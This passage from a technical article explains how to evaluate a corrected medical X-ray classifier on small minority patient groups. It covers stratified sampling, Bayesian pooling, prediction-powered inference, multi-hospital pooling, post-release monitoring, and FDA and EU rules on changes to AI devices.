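where π_g is the group's share of patients and A_g is its measured accuracy. With 95% accuracy in the large groups and 80% in the small ones, the overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80, or about 94%. Its margin of error is about four points, compared with three for a random sample of 200. That is a small price for much better information on the minority groups.

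The developer still has to find 50 patients in each small group, perhaps by searching several years of records. The search should not depend on the classifier's answers, because looking for these patients among its mistakes will make it seem worse than it is. Collecting only images with the most obvious markers will make the test unusually easy or hard. Old images may also come from scanners the hospital no longer uses.

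### Borrowing strength from other groups

A Bayesian model combines a small group's results with what is known about similar groups. In a common version, the log odds of a correct answer in group g are μ + u_g, where μ is shared by all groups and u_g is the group's departure from it. The model assumes that these departures follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. If τ is small, the model pulls every group's estimate strongly towards μ, and if τ is large, each estimate stays close to the group's own result.

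Borrowing results from other groups helps when those groups are similar. Suppose the classifier is right for 20 of 25 healthy patients with a marker, and results for the same kind of patient at other hospitals also average 80%. If the developer counts the outside results as equivalent to 25 more patients, the estimate stays at 80% and the interval narrows from 61–91% to about 68–90%.

Pooling can also hide the failure a developer is looking for. Suppose only 15 of the 25 are correct, and the statistical model pools them with the hospital's large groups, where accuracy is 95%. With the same weight on the outside evidence, the estimate becomes (15 + 23.75)/50, or 78%, instead of the measured 60%. Because shortcuts make the minority groups different from the majority, pooling should combine results for the same minority group across hospitals. Four groups are also too few to estimate τ well,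 so the result depends heavily on what the developer assumes about it.

### A few expert labels and many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a second model to label images that no expert has read, then uses a small expert-labelled set to correct that model's errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. To estimate an average θ, it computes

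θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)]

The first sum runs over N images with only machine labels, and the second over n images that also have expert labels. For a test of accuracy, y is 1 if the classifier agrees with the expert and 0 otherwise, and f is 1 if the classifier agrees with the second model. The second term measures how far the machine labels mislead, and it removes that error on average. The 95% interval is

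θ̂ ± 1.96 √(s²_(f−y)/n + s²_f/N)

where s² stands for the variance of the quantity named in its subscript.

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 unread X-rays with a marker, and experts read another 100 drawn at random from the same patients. The corrected classifier agrees with the second model on 82% of the 2,000. On the 100, it agrees with the second model on 84 and with the experts on 78. The classifier's estimated accuracy is 0.82 + (0.78 − 0.84) = 0.76, or 76%.

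If the experts and the second model disagree about whether the classifier is right on 12 of the 100 images, the margin is 6.9 points. The 100 expert labels alone would give 78% with a margin of 8.1 points, so adding the machine labels narrows the margin as much as about 39 more expert labels would. Treating all the machine labels as true would give 82% with a misleadingly narrow margin.

The method assumes nothing about the second model's accuracy. The second model can even share the classifier's shortcut, because the expert labels will reveal the mistakes the two have in common, though the gain in precision will then be small. The method does require that the expert-labelled images are a random sample of the same patients as the others, and that the second model did not train on any of them. The interval formula also requires a reasonably large n.

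When the second model is poor, the original formula can do worse than the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the machine labels by a weight chosen from the data. The weight falls towards zero when the machine labels are useless. In the example above, the best weight is about 0.67 and the margin shrinks to 6.4 points.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026) worked out how many expert labels this saves in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. With plenty of unlabelled images, the fraction saved is roughly R², the squared correlation between the machine labels and the truth. They applied the calculation to three biomedical problems, planning a study with 80% power for each. The table shows the results with the best second model they tried.

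| What the study estimates | R² | Unlabelled cases | Expert labels needed without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of two cell types in the pancreas | 0.98 | 500 | 785 | 306 |
| Average blood pressure | 0.26 | 2,000 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | below 0.05 | 10,000 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

The saving for pancreas cells falls short of 98% because there were only 500 unlabelled cells. The melanoma result is the most relevant here, and it is discouraging because machine labelling saved only 38 expert labels. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, but only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, and predictions of something that rare correlate weakly with the true labels.

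Minority groups have the same problem. In the worked example, only 5% of patients with a marker are healthy. If experts read 100 randomly chosen images from patients with a marker, about five would come from healthy patients, so the estimate would mostly describe diseased ones. The developer can't run the method within the minority group alone, because membership depends on the diagnosis, which nobody knows for the unread images.

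A second model may help more when comparing the original and corrected classifiers. Showing a gain of 15 points took 85 images when the correction repaired 20% of answers and broke 5%. A second model that predicted these changes with an R² of 0.3 would reduce that to about 60 images, according to Chen and colleagues' formula for paired data. But predicting which answers a correction will repair is harder than predicting the diagnosis. The formulas also become unreliable below 20 to 25 expert labels, and some hospitals have only that many minority patients.

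A related approach evaluates several classifiers at once. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) fits a statistical model to the classifiers' scores and a few true labels, and reports estimation errors 5.1 times smaller than with the labelled data alone. It tested the method in four fields, including healthcare. However, if all the classifiers had learned the same shortcut, their agreement could look like accuracy.

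Developers can also choose which images the experts read. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) studies this choice. One of its experiments simulates a hospital that has scored every CheXpert X-ray for an enlarged heart but can get expert labels for only some of them. To test for a shortcut, the experts could read more of the X-rays that have a marker but that the second model classifies as healthy. Every image would still need a known chance of selection so that the developer can weight the results to represent the real patients.

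### Fixing the analysis and pooling hospitals

With few minority patients, small choices can change the outcome, so the developer should make them before seeing the results. The choices include which group is the main one, which version of McNemar's test to use, how large a loss is acceptable elsewhere and which images to exclude. Mulliqi and colleagues published a plan of this kind for their prostate cancer system. It fixes the thresholds for a diagnosis before validation begins and keeps the pathologists and the system from seeing each other's assessments. It also lets new hospitals join later without moving any patient from one set to another.

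The most direct way to get more minority patients is to add hospitals. Ten hospitals with ten such patients each would provide 100. The hospitals don't have to share images, because each can run both versions of the classifier and report only how many answers the correction fixed and how many it made wrong.

Spreading the patients over several hospitals also helps to predict how the classifier will do at a new one. If results from patients at the same hospital have a correlation of 0.1, 100 patients from ten hospitals provide about as much information as 53 independent patients, while 100 from a single hospital provide only about as much as nine. Pooled accuracy can hide poor performance at one site. If accuracy is 90% at nine hospitals and 30% at the tenth, the pooled figure is 84%. Ten patients per site are enough to detect a drop that large, but not a fall to 75%.

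### Watching the classifier after release

A hospital can keep testing the corrected classifier on new patients. If it takes 10,000 X-rays a year, it will see about 200 patients from a group that makes up 2% of its patients, so one year of monitoring can show what the original test set was too small to show. The hospital can begin by running the classifier without showing doctors its answers, so that its mistakes don't affect anyone's care.

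Monitoring requires a reliable diagnosis for each patient, which may arrive months later or only for those who had further tests. If doctors order those tests because the classifier flagged a patient, the patients it missed will be under-represented and its sensitivity will look too high. Having an expert review the images from a random sample of patients it classified as healthy would correct for this.

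Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A hospital that tests each month's patients separately at the usual 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed. It should therefore decide in advance how often to look and what result would make it withdraw the classifier.

### What regulators ask for

Removing a shortcut changes the classifier, so an already approved medical device may need a new review. In the United States, a manufacturer must submit a new premarket notification for a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 amendment to the device law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can instead authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make specified changes without a new submission.

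Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a predetermined change control plan for AI software should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. A developer who discovers a shortcut after clearance can use the plan only if it already covers the kind of retraining needed to correct it. The protocol has to state the tests and the results required to pass, so it also commits the developer to an analysis before the data arrive.

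In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires the organisation that certified a device to assess substantial changes to it. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification of a high-risk system. It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use if the provider specified those changes in the original assessment.

Neither the US nor the EU regulatory system sets a minimum number of patients per subgroup. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on the life cycle of AI devices calls for results in relevant subgroups with confidence intervals, and the AI Act calls for test data that are "sufficiently representative". The developer has to justify the sample size and identify healthy patients with a marker as a relevant subgroup.
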